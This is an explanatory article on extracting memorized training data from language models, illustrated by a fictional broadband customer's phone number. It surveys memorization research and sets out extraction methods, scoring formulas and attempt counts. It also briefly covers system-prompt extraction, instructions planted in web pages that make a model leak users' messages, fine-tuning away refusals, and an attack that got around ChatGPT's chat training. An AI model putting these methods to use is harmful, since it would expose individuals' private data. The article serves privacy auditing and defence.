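# Training-data extraction from machine-learning models: how it works, how it differs from a database leak, and which safeguards belong to data engineering

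## What training-data extraction is and where a disclosure can begin

Training-data extraction is the recovery of training records from a machine-learning model. Someone types a prompt, and the model outputs a passage from its training data, word for word or nearly so. This doesn't require breaking into a file store. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes extraction as a privacy attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and credits Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration on generative language models. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, note that almost all the early research treated extraction as a privacy problem. It has since become a copyright question too. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI.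 Courts have split on whether a model can itself be a copy. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the pictures it was trained on.

### One customer's record

Suppose a support agent at a broadband company takes a call and types a note into the ticket database: "Customer Ilse Varga, callback number 555-0147, router drops connection since Tuesday." The database's access control, the rules that decide which user or program may read a file, database row or service, lets only support staff read the note there. A year later, the company wants a model that drafts replies to customers, so an engineer exports two hundred thousand old tickets, including Varga's, into a training set without removing names or phone numbers.

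Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, and training produces its weights, a very large collection of numbers that set how strongly each node in one layer influences the nodes in the next. A program runs a sequence of tokens through the layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training text.

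The company starts with a base model, which another developer has trained on a huge collection of web text and which continues whatever text it receives. (Further training on sample conversations and on human ratings of answers turns a base model into a chat model, which answers users and refuses some requests.) The company then fine-tunes the base model on its tickets, which means training it further on a smaller and usually more specific dataset. Each ticket shifts the weights a little.

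The company puts the finished model on its website as a help assistant. A stranger opens the chat window and types "Customer Ilse Varga, callback number". The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a decoding procedure picks one, and the program appends it to the text. This cycle repeats until the output reads 555-0147. The stranger never had an account on the ticket database, and the database's log has no entry for this disclosure because nobody read the database.

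How likely was that? The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt p and a continuation y of n tokens:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Varga's number ends in 0147, and this example treats each digit as one token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If training left no trace of the number and the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, the chance of sampling 0147 is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. If the trace is strong enough to give each correct digit a probability of 0.95, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would then return these four digits every time.

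### Memorization, extraction and their neighbours

Memorization means that the weights encode a specific piece of training data in a form that someone could in principle recover. Extraction means making the model output it. Memorization happens during training, before any outsider can query the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "extraction" only for deliberate attempts and "regurgitation" for any case where a model reproduces training data, whatever the user intended. An honest customer who asks for help with a callback note might also receive Varga's number, which would expose it just as a deliberate attempt would.

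The stranger's prompt supplied Varga's name but none of the digits, so the digits came from the model. One objection is that such output should be attributed to the prompt instead. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper's prompts were a misuse of the product. The economist Tyler Cowen made the objection more sharply. He argued that if you measure a toothpick in the right way and convert the result to binary, you can read today's paper off it, so why not sue the toothpick company? But the toothpick differs from the model because the instructions for measuring it supply all the information.

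Some prompts already contain the text that the model returns. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a chat model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat passages that they pasted into the prompt: 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both sets at the same rate, so repeating the training passages is no evidence that it had memorized them. Likewise, a stranger who types Varga's full number and gets it back has extracted nothing. Researchers more often use a test called discoverable extraction, in which they give the model the start of a known training passage (the prefix) and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). A stranger trying to extract Varga's number would query the model in the same way, but would have to guess the prefix.

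Nobody can point to the weights that hold the phone number. Lemley and Cooper stress that the people who build models typically don't know which pieces of training data the weights retain, or where; they are not keeping this as a trade secret. The weights retain only some of the training data. Given a short snippet of the book's opening, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced plausible, similar prose but no near-verbatim copy. Failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the weights don't contain it, since an untried prompt might bring it out. Successful extraction is better evidence that they do, at least for long passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) cites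 Carlini's reasoning that when a model outputs a large and unique enough piece of training data, the only possible explanation is that it has somehow stored it. This reasoning is weaker for a phone number, which is unique but short, because a model that outputs enough numbers will sometimes produce a real one by luck.

Four other attacks are easy to confuse with extraction.

- Membership inference works out from a model's behaviour whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set, which can be harmful in itself: MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a lecture on attacks of this kind, gives the example of a model whose developer trained it only on patients with HIV.
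- Attribute inference fills in a missing sensitive field, such as whether Varga is behind on her bills, for someone who already has the rest of her record.
- Model inversion searches for inputs that a classifier scores highly for some class, and so yields something typical of the class (a face that resembles the training photographs, say) and not any one training record.
- Model stealing, which NIST confusingly calls "model extraction", uses queries to recover a model's weights or architecture, or to build a working substitute, and its target is the developer's property and not Varga's number.

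### What the attacker holds

The stranger in the chat window has query access, meaning they can send inputs and read the outputs. Some services return only text, while others also return probabilities or let the user change how random the sampling is. MIT gives a typical list of assumptions for a cloud service that labels images. The attacker can submit any image, see the probability of each label, and might know the architecture from a published paper. The attacker cannot see the network's inner layers or send more than a thousand queries an hour.

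Someone who holds the weights has none of these limits. They can run the model on their own machine, with any decoding procedure and as often as their hardware allows. They can compute the probability of 555-0147 directly instead of waiting for it to appear in an output. If the model refuses, they can fine-tune it to stop refusing, an attack that NIST lists by name. They also avoid any output filter, a check that blocks or changes a response before the user sees it, because the filter is separate from the model and runs on the company's server. A deployed service may therefore withhold text that its model has memorized, as Lemley and Cooper observe.

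This attacker may not need to steal the weights, because developers publish those of many models for anyone to download. In MIT's second case, a hospital releases a model trained on its own patients' data and has to assume that attackers know all the weights but can't get into its servers. NIST's term "white-box" doesn't fit this attacker well, because a white-box attacker also has the training data, and someone who already has the tickets has no reason to extract them. The attacker to worry about is one of NIST's "gray-box" types, who has the model but not the data.

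### Text that the model never learned

An assistant can also disclose a number that didn't come from its weights, because many assistants look things up before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database or a set of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the help assistant works this way and the search retrieves Varga's ticket while answering another customer, her number leaks, but the model has only copied it from the prompt. NIST notes that users can get database rows and passages from PDF files out of such systems simply by asking for them.

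Other parts of the prompt leak in the same way. A developer usually puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. In experiments that NIST cites, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of such prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets. Other users' messages are also at risk. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page for a user may pass on that user's messages.

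If the company deletes Varga's ticket, the search stops finding it and that leak ends. The fine-tuned model still completes her number, because deleting the ticket doesn't change the model's weights. Conversations can move from one group to the other, because they become training data when a provider trains its next model on users' prompts.

### Information disclosure, and the four places it can begin

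Security engineers' standard term for all of these leaks is information disclosure. It is one of the six categories of threat in STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, along with spoofing, tampering, repudiation, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft defines information disclosure as the exposure of information to individuals who should not have access to it, such as when users read a file without permission or an intruder reads data travelling between two computers. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues pair each threat with the property it violates, which for information disclosure is confidentiality.

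Their method is to draw the system as a diagram of data stores, data flows, processes and outside parties, and then ask which threats apply to each part. Information disclosure applies to stores, flows and processes. They write that processes are less straightforward, because a running program holds valuable data in memory, and an attacker who can read that memory might not have to break into the database. A fine-tuned model is even less straightforward, because it runs as a process but its weights are also a store of ticket text, and the company's diagram probably does not show them as a store.

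*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) proposes defining a training set's confidentiality by comparing two models, one trained on the set as it stands and the other on the same set with one entry swapped for a random one. The set is confidential if, for any entry, an observer of the first model can infer only what they could have inferred from the second. Some methods can't meet this definition because the training set is part of the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels each new item by finding the most similar training item, so whoever deploys the model hands over the set. In Varga's case, if the assistant completes her number only when her ticket was in the training set, the ticket was the source.

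"Information disclosure" is the name of a harm, so to work out who should have done what differently, it helps to ask where the disclosure began. It could have begun in any of four places. In data preparation, the engineer may have left names and numbers in the exported tickets. In training, the procedure may have let a single ticket leave a recoverable trace. In serving the model, the company may have opened the assistant to strangers without an output filter, or let its search fetch other customers' tickets. In storage, someone may have left the exported tickets or the weights in a folder that outsiders can read. Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the making and use of a generative model into eight stages, from the creation of the original material to the user's query and the further training that makes a chat model. Storage is not a separate stage in their scheme, since there are files to guard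 at nearly every stage. They also point out that different organizations may run different stages, so the people who could have prevented a leak may not work for the organization that has to explain it.

For any failure, then, we should ask which change would have prevented it. Replacing the phone numbers before training would have stopped the stranger, but stricter permissions on the ticket database would not, because the stranger never accessed it. An output filter that catches phone numbers would also have stopped this stranger, but not someone with a copy of the weights. If the stranger had instead found the exported tickets in an open folder, the model would not have been involved, and changing the folder's permissions would have been the whole remedy.

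## How a model's weights come to hold training records

The stranger in the chat window got Ilse Varga's phone number because training had made the model more likely to output it. No engineer asked for this to happen. A training program only tries to reduce a number called the loss, and learning a customer's phone number reduces the loss just as learning a rule of grammar does.

### How one exact string becomes likely

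The loss measures how badly a model predicts the tokens that actually come next. For a passage x of T tokens and a model with weights θ, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, write it as an average, which in the usual case comes to:

ℓ(θ; x) = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

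A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30 (the logarithms are natural). The program then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η × ∇ℓ(θ; x)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The loss is the negative logarithm of the passage's probability, divided by T, so a step that lowers the loss makes that exact passage more likely.

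The last four digits of Varga's number serve as an example. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the network, and each training step directly changes the ten scores from which the model computes the probabilities of the ten digits. The scores start equal. With a step of size 1, the correct digit's score rises by one minus that digit's probability, and every other digit's score falls by that digit's probability.

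| Steps taken on the ticket | Probability of each correct digit | Loss per digit | Chance of sampling all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.232 | 1.46 | 0.29% |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.88 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.685 | 0.38 | 22% |

Four steps make each correct digit about seven times as likely and the whole string about 2,200 times as likely. Greedy decoding would return 0147 after a single step, because each correct digit then has a probability of 0.232, compared with 0.085 for each wrong digit. A real network learns less steadily, because the ticket's step changes weights that all the other tickets also use, and their steps change those weights again.

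Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured such steps on real models. They took one gradient step on a single passage, recorded how far its loss fell, and undid the change before moving to the next passage. Then they fine-tuned the models and checked which passages had been memorized. On web text, books, code and mathematics, between 39% and 78% of the memorized passages came from the quarter whose loss had dropped fastest among passages with a similar starting loss. *Apertus* (2025) provides evidence from the opposite case, describing two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, whose loss skips selected tokens. Neither model reproduced book passages that its developers had inserted up to 128 times.

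None of this requires overfitting, which in the usual sense means a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on text it has not seen. Suppose the company's two hundred thousand tickets average fifty tokens, or ten million tokens in total. Learning Varga's four digits reduces the total loss by about 9, which is less than a millionth per token. The change also mainly affects predictions after the words "Ilse Varga, callback number", which no held-out ticket contains, so an engineer watching the loss on held-out tickets would see nothing wrong.

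In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Memorization rose well before performance on held-out text began to worsen, and larger models had memorized more by that point. They counted a token as memorized whenever it was the model's top choice, so their figures include tokens that any competent model would guess. A finding more relevant to Varga is that the models learned nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, perhaps because names and numbers identify individual training examples.

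### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In the classic measurements, published in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from their training set, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They used discoverable extraction and counted a success only when greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They found three log-linear relationships, in which multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds about the same number of percentage points to the extraction rate each time.

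Repetition was one cause of memorization. The models reproduced passages with hundreds of copies in the Pile far more often than passages with only a few. They occasionally reproduced the rarer passages too, so deduplication can't remove the whole risk.

Larger models also reproduced more of the test passages, with a tenfold increase in size adding 19 percentage points. Because larger models are better at guessing text they haven't seen, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Guessing therefore accounts for only a small part of the result.

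Prompt length affects how much memorized text a model reproduces, but not how much its weights hold. The largest model reproduced 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Someone who tests with short prompts will miss much of what a model holds.

These percentages don't apply to a typical page, because they come from a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with repeated text. The researchers estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

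The size effect also holds in newer models. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. The share of passages memorized grew as N^0.39 to N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger memorizes roughly 2.5 to 7 times as many. The largest model had also memorized 93% to 95% of the passages that the smallest had, so scaling up mostly adds to what smaller models already memorize.

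### Inserted passages and near-copies

Text that occurs often on the web also differs from other text in other ways. Software licences, for example, are formulaic as well as common. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to choose at random which passages to repeat. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

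Repetition mattered here too, but its effect depended on the size of the training set. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones. Traces of a text also appeared before a model could reproduce it in full. In one of the larger models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but exact reproduction began to show only at sixteen. When a biography appeared sixteen times, an attacker who already had the rest of the text could pick out a missing detail almost every time, but did much worse with only the person's name. The models also memorized only some of the details in a biography.

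If the dilution result carries over to fine-tuning, the broadband company faces a greater risk, because one ticket among ten million tokens would affect the model's weights far more than one web page among trillions.

Inexact copies of a passage also help a model memorize it. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted 100-token passages and altered versions of them into training data. They then used the success of membership inference on the original passage to measure how many exact copies each altered version was worth. A version with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and a version with half of them replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. The effect came mostly from overlapping words, and shared meaning added little. In SlimPajama, a public training set from which duplicate documents had already been removed,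 a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. At 0.6 each, these would add the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies, and a search for exact matches would miss them.

When a model learns two passages equally fast, which one it memorizes may depend on how often their fragments appear elsewhere in the training data. In the mathematics data, Borkar and colleagues counted how often each passage's eight-token fragments appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning set. Among the passages learned fast, the median count was 4,700 for those the model memorized and 35 for the others. Emails were an exception until they counted longer fragments, probably because so many emails share headers and disclaimers. If Varga rang five times about her router, the five tickets may be worded differently but all contain "callback number 555-0147".

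### Feldman's argument from the long tail

It would be natural to treat all this as a defect that better training will cure. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some tasks there is no cure without a loss of accuracy. His subject is classification, in which a model attaches a label to each item. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with item xᵢ and label yᵢ, he defines memorization as a difference between two probabilities:

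mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without example i labels xᵢ as yᵢ]

A large value means that the model gets the label right only because it saw that very example.

A dataset of n bird photographs contains many kinds, by species, angle and background, and a long tail of these kinds appears only once. Some of these one-off photographs belong to kinds that make up about one in n of all bird photographs. These kinds will turn up again, so fitting the single example improves accuracy on future cases. Other one-offs are outliers that will almost never recur, and fitting them doesn't improve accuracy. A training procedure can't distinguish the two from a single example. When the tail is long, the useful rare kinds together account for too many future cases to ignore, so a procedure with near-optimal accuracy has to fit the outliers as well. In Feldman's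 numerical case, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only examples of their kind. Not fitting them raises the error by about 7 percentage points, in a problem where the best achievable error is about 15%.

The argument assumes that the labels of rare items can't be worked out from the other examples, and that learning one example helps with others of its kind, an effect Feldman calls coupling. It is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, according to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu prove that, for several simple classification problems, an accurate model needs to retain less information about its training data as the number of examples grows.

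The argument applies poorly to Varga's phone number, which is a string and not a label. Knowing the number doesn't help the assistant answer any other customer, so there is no coupling. Feldman's theorem may explain why a good model has to retain some rare examples, but it gives the company no reason to keep phone numbers in the tickets.

### How much eight billion parameters can hold

Weights can hold only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704. A trained model's probabilities can be used to encode memorized strings in fewer bits, and the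 total bits saved across the dataset is the amount memorized. As the datasets grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a fair summary of Morris and colleagues' data, which averaged 3.51 bits for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32, with single models ranging from 2.9 to 4.2. Other experiments give lower estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed Morris and colleagues but used random labels, arrived at about 0.8. The largest model behind the 3.6 figure had 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating to one 400 times larger.

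With that caution, the arithmetic is short:

- 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 0.8 bits per parameter it would be 0.8 gigabytes.
- Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Dividing 28.8 billion bits by 15 trillion tokens gives 0.0019 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens.

(Their figure of 7 terabytes for that training set would mean half a byte per token, too little for ordinary text, so the comparison per token is safer.)

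A model with so little capacity can't hold most of its training set, but the average doesn't show how that capacity is divided. A random ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits, so a million of them would need 33 million bits, about 0.1% of the capacity, plus some more to link each number to a name. The model could hold all of them in full, and the average would still be 0.0019 bits per token. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce one novel but not another, which shows how uneven the division can be.

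Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text that they had carefully deduplicated. As that dataset grew, the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes were good guesses. This suggests that the average passage that occurs only once is at low risk of extraction, but the result doesn't cover repeated passages or training sets that are small relative to the model.

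### Records seen once and records seen early

Many apparent cases of a model memorizing a passage after a single exposure have other explanations. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined passages that a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family could reproduce although they seemed rare in its training data. About half were templates whose variable part was usually in the prompt, and a fifth had variants that differed in spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest were number sequences, repetitions and combinations of common patterns. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 "memorized" passages from the training data. A model trained without them still completed a significant fraction.

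Huang and colleagues then inserted new passages exactly once and went on training. At best, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens in a row, or about 5 when they had shuffled the passage into nonsense. Larger batches, in which each step averages over more passages, lowered the figure for normal text. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite effect for passages seen more than 32 times. Twelve tokens cover a small part of a book page but more than a whole phone number. However, a string of digits is more like the shuffled text than normal text, so one exposure would put Varga's number near the limit of what the model could reproduce.

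Whether a record's trace in the weights lasts depends on the training steps that follow. Eichin and colleagues took 128 passages, half of them memorized, and estimated at successive stages of training how updates from other text affected the model's loss on each one. For memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data, those updates tended to push the loss back up, so the passages needed repetition to stay memorized. For memorized passages with five copies or fewer, the updates were close to neutral, so the passages stayed memorized because little was overwriting them. The groups were small and the updates simulated, so this mechanism is plausible but not settled.

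Overwriting also explains why a model may forget early data. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a single batch of random strings, with between 1 and 100 copies of each, and found that all of them became harder to recover as training continued. In Hubble, a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. Wei and colleagues could extract more of the same texts when they inserted them only in the last quarter than when they spread them over the whole run.

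However, models don't forget reliably. Tirumala and colleagues found that forgetting levels off with some text still memorized, and that larger models retain more. Jagielski and colleagues constructed cases in which a trace of the training data never fades. Results in *Apertus* hint that passages from the earlier part of training stuck better, though that model was trained with an altered loss. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reports that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, possibly because before that they lack the grasp of language needed to encode whole passages. A passage that a model no longer outputs may still be stored in its weights. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* cites work in which small changes to the weights brought back complex sequences that a model had seen only once.

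The company's tickets have the worst position in this order. Fine-tuning comes last, and unless the company trains the model further, nothing overwrites them.

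## Getting training text and images out of a model

The fine-tuned assistant now holds Varga's number, but an attacker still has to make the model output it. The attacker may not know any customer's name, may know Varga's name and how the company words its tickets, or may even have a copy of her ticket with the number blacked out. Extraction methods exist for all of these starting points, and they require anywhere from one query to 175 million.

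### Generating text and ranking it

An attacker who knows nothing about the training data can have the model generate a lot of text and then look for the passages most likely to be copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this to GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages.

The hard part is choosing which passages to check. A high probability is a poor guide on its own, because a model also gives high probabilities to repeated words and stock phrases. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for passages that were far more probable under GPT-2 than a second model, called the reference model, would lead one to expect. In its simplest form, the score of a passage x is:

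score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

Suppose an attacker compares the broadband company's assistant with the base model it was built on. If the assistant gives each of the last four digits of Varga's phone number a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives each 0.1, the four digits together are (0.95/0.1)⁴, or about 8,100, times as probable under the assistant. For the phrase "thank you for calling", both models might give each word a probability of 0.9, which makes the ratio 1. Ranking by this ratio puts the phone number far above the greeting, although the assistant gives the two similar probabilities.

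The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of scoring it, and took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. OpenAI had never released the training set, so GPT-2's creators helped check the candidates against it. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were word-for-word copies of training text, including 67% of those from the best combination. These figures measure how often the attacker's best guesses were right, not how much of its training data GPT-2 had memorized.

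The copies included names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs, computer code and long random identifiers. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already online as the contact information for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can still infringe someone's privacy by repeating such details outside the context they were meant for.

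Some of these strings came from a single document in the training set, but GPT-2 still trained on them repeatedly. A string can occur many times on the same web page, and training went through the whole dataset about 12 times. These cases are therefore consistent with the later finding that models reproduce very little of the text they were trained on only once.

An attacker who generates and ranks samples cannot control whose data comes out, so this is a poor way to target Varga in particular. A model can also disclose training data without any attack. OpenAI published 1,000 samples from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among them.

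### Repeated attempts at one passage

Someone who knows how a passage begins can prompt the model with that opening to try to extract the rest. The usual 50-token test of discoverable extraction does this, but with greedy decoding it gives only a yes-or-no result for each passage.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that a passage can fail an extraction test based on greedy decoding and still be extractable. In one of their examples, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of the continuation right under greedy decoding. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the text diverged from the original. Given the correct token at that point, the model would have ranked every later one first. With top-k sampling, which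 draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and k set to 40, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

They therefore replace the yes or no with a probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is:

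P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach a chance of at least p, the attacker needs n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) attempts.

| Chance per attempt (q) | Chance after 100 attempts | Chance after 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 23,025 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 2,302 |
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | 230 |

At q = 0.001, an attacker who could make a thousand queries an hour would have a 90% chance of extracting the passage in less than two and a half hours. A greedy test may miss the same passage. Greedy decoding fails if a wrong token outranks the right one at any point, and repeating the test gives the same result.

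The difference matters even more across a whole dataset. Suppose each of the company's 200,000 tickets has q = 0.001, and the model ranks a wrong digit above the right one at some point in each phone number. Greedy decoding would then extract no phone numbers, but sampling once per ticket would produce about 200 correct ones. The attacker would still have to find them among the 200,000 outputs. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often possible because people can check a phone number or a credit card number by other means.

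Anyone who has the passage and can see token probabilities can compute q from a single run of the model, without generating thousands of samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by also generating 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed. The company holds the tickets, so it could compute q for every one of them, but a stranger with only the chat window doesn't know the digits and has to keep sampling.

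Hayes and colleagues also found that greedy tests missed more as models grew larger and as passages occurred more often in the training data. They chose not to set a general threshold for an acceptable q, because a developer might tolerate a high value for a stock phrase but not for someone's personal data.

### Near-copies and partly memorized passages

A test that requires an exact match also misses an output that differs from the original by one comma. A fuller measure would add up the probabilities of all continuations close to the training passage, but there are far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two places. Random sampling can estimate the total, but if the total is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

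Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, reduce the computation needed to estimate this risk to about that of generating 20 samples. Their program keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step, it extends each one with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last step, it has up to 800 finished continuations with their exact probabilities. It then adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the training passage, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The true risk is at least this sum.

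The search works because memorized text stays close to the top of the model's ranking. A 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.001 has a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token. It can depart from the top-ranked token at most nine times, so a search that follows the highest-ranked tokens is likely to find it.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of producing something within five edits. The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data, counting a passage as extractable in the probabilistic tests if its probability was at least 0.001:

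| Test | Exact text | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test (top left cell) found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test found. Chance alone doesn't explain the extra matches, since the rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training.

How much small differences from the original matter depends on what was extracted. Many of those in *The Great Gatsby* were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and a copyright owner would hardly care about them. But a phone number with one wrong digit no longer identifies the right person. The method is also more useful for auditing than for attacking, because it requires the original passage for comparison.

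In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) consider an attacker who has only the beginning of a passage. They count the tokens in the rest of the passage that the model would fail to rank first when given the correct preceding text. They tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages. It ranked all ten first in 10.5% of the passages, missed one in 8.2% and missed two in 10.6%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, extracts only the passages with no misses, even though the model misses just one or two tokens in another 18.8%.

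Their attack applies the idea behind generate-and-rank to every token. It takes the 20 most probable next tokens and compares each one's probability under the target model with its probability under a small reference model. In their main experiments, the score of a candidate token v was:

score(v) = 2 × p_target(v) / (1.5 × p_reference(v) + 0.5)

Suppose the target model assigns a probability of 0.45 to a generic word and 0.40 to the true training token, while the reference model assigns them 0.50 and 0.02. Greedy decoding would pick the generic word. The attack scores the generic word 0.72 and the true token 1.51, so it picks the true token. The constant 0.5 prevents a token from being chosen merely because the reference model gives it a near-zero probability. Without this constant, the attack recovered almost nothing.

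The gains were modest. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered an average of 9.1% of the passages with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. It also got wrong about 13% of the passages that greedy decoding would have got right, so an attacker would want to use both methods. These rates are for ten-token endings, so they aren't comparable with results from 50-token tests, though ten tokens are enough for a phone number. A reference model with 70 million parameters worked against a target with 12 billion. The attacker needs token probabilities, which a plain chat window doesn't show.

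### Deployed chat products

The methods described so far work best on a model that continues whatever text it receives. A chat product answers the user instead, so a stranger who types the first half of a ticket may get an offer of help rather than the rest of it.

The second half may still be extractable. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted other training text from ChatGPT by getting around its chat training, which made it output training data 150 times as often as in normal use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which includes a shortened account of the work, describes it as the first large-scale attack to extract memorized data from a deployed chat model.

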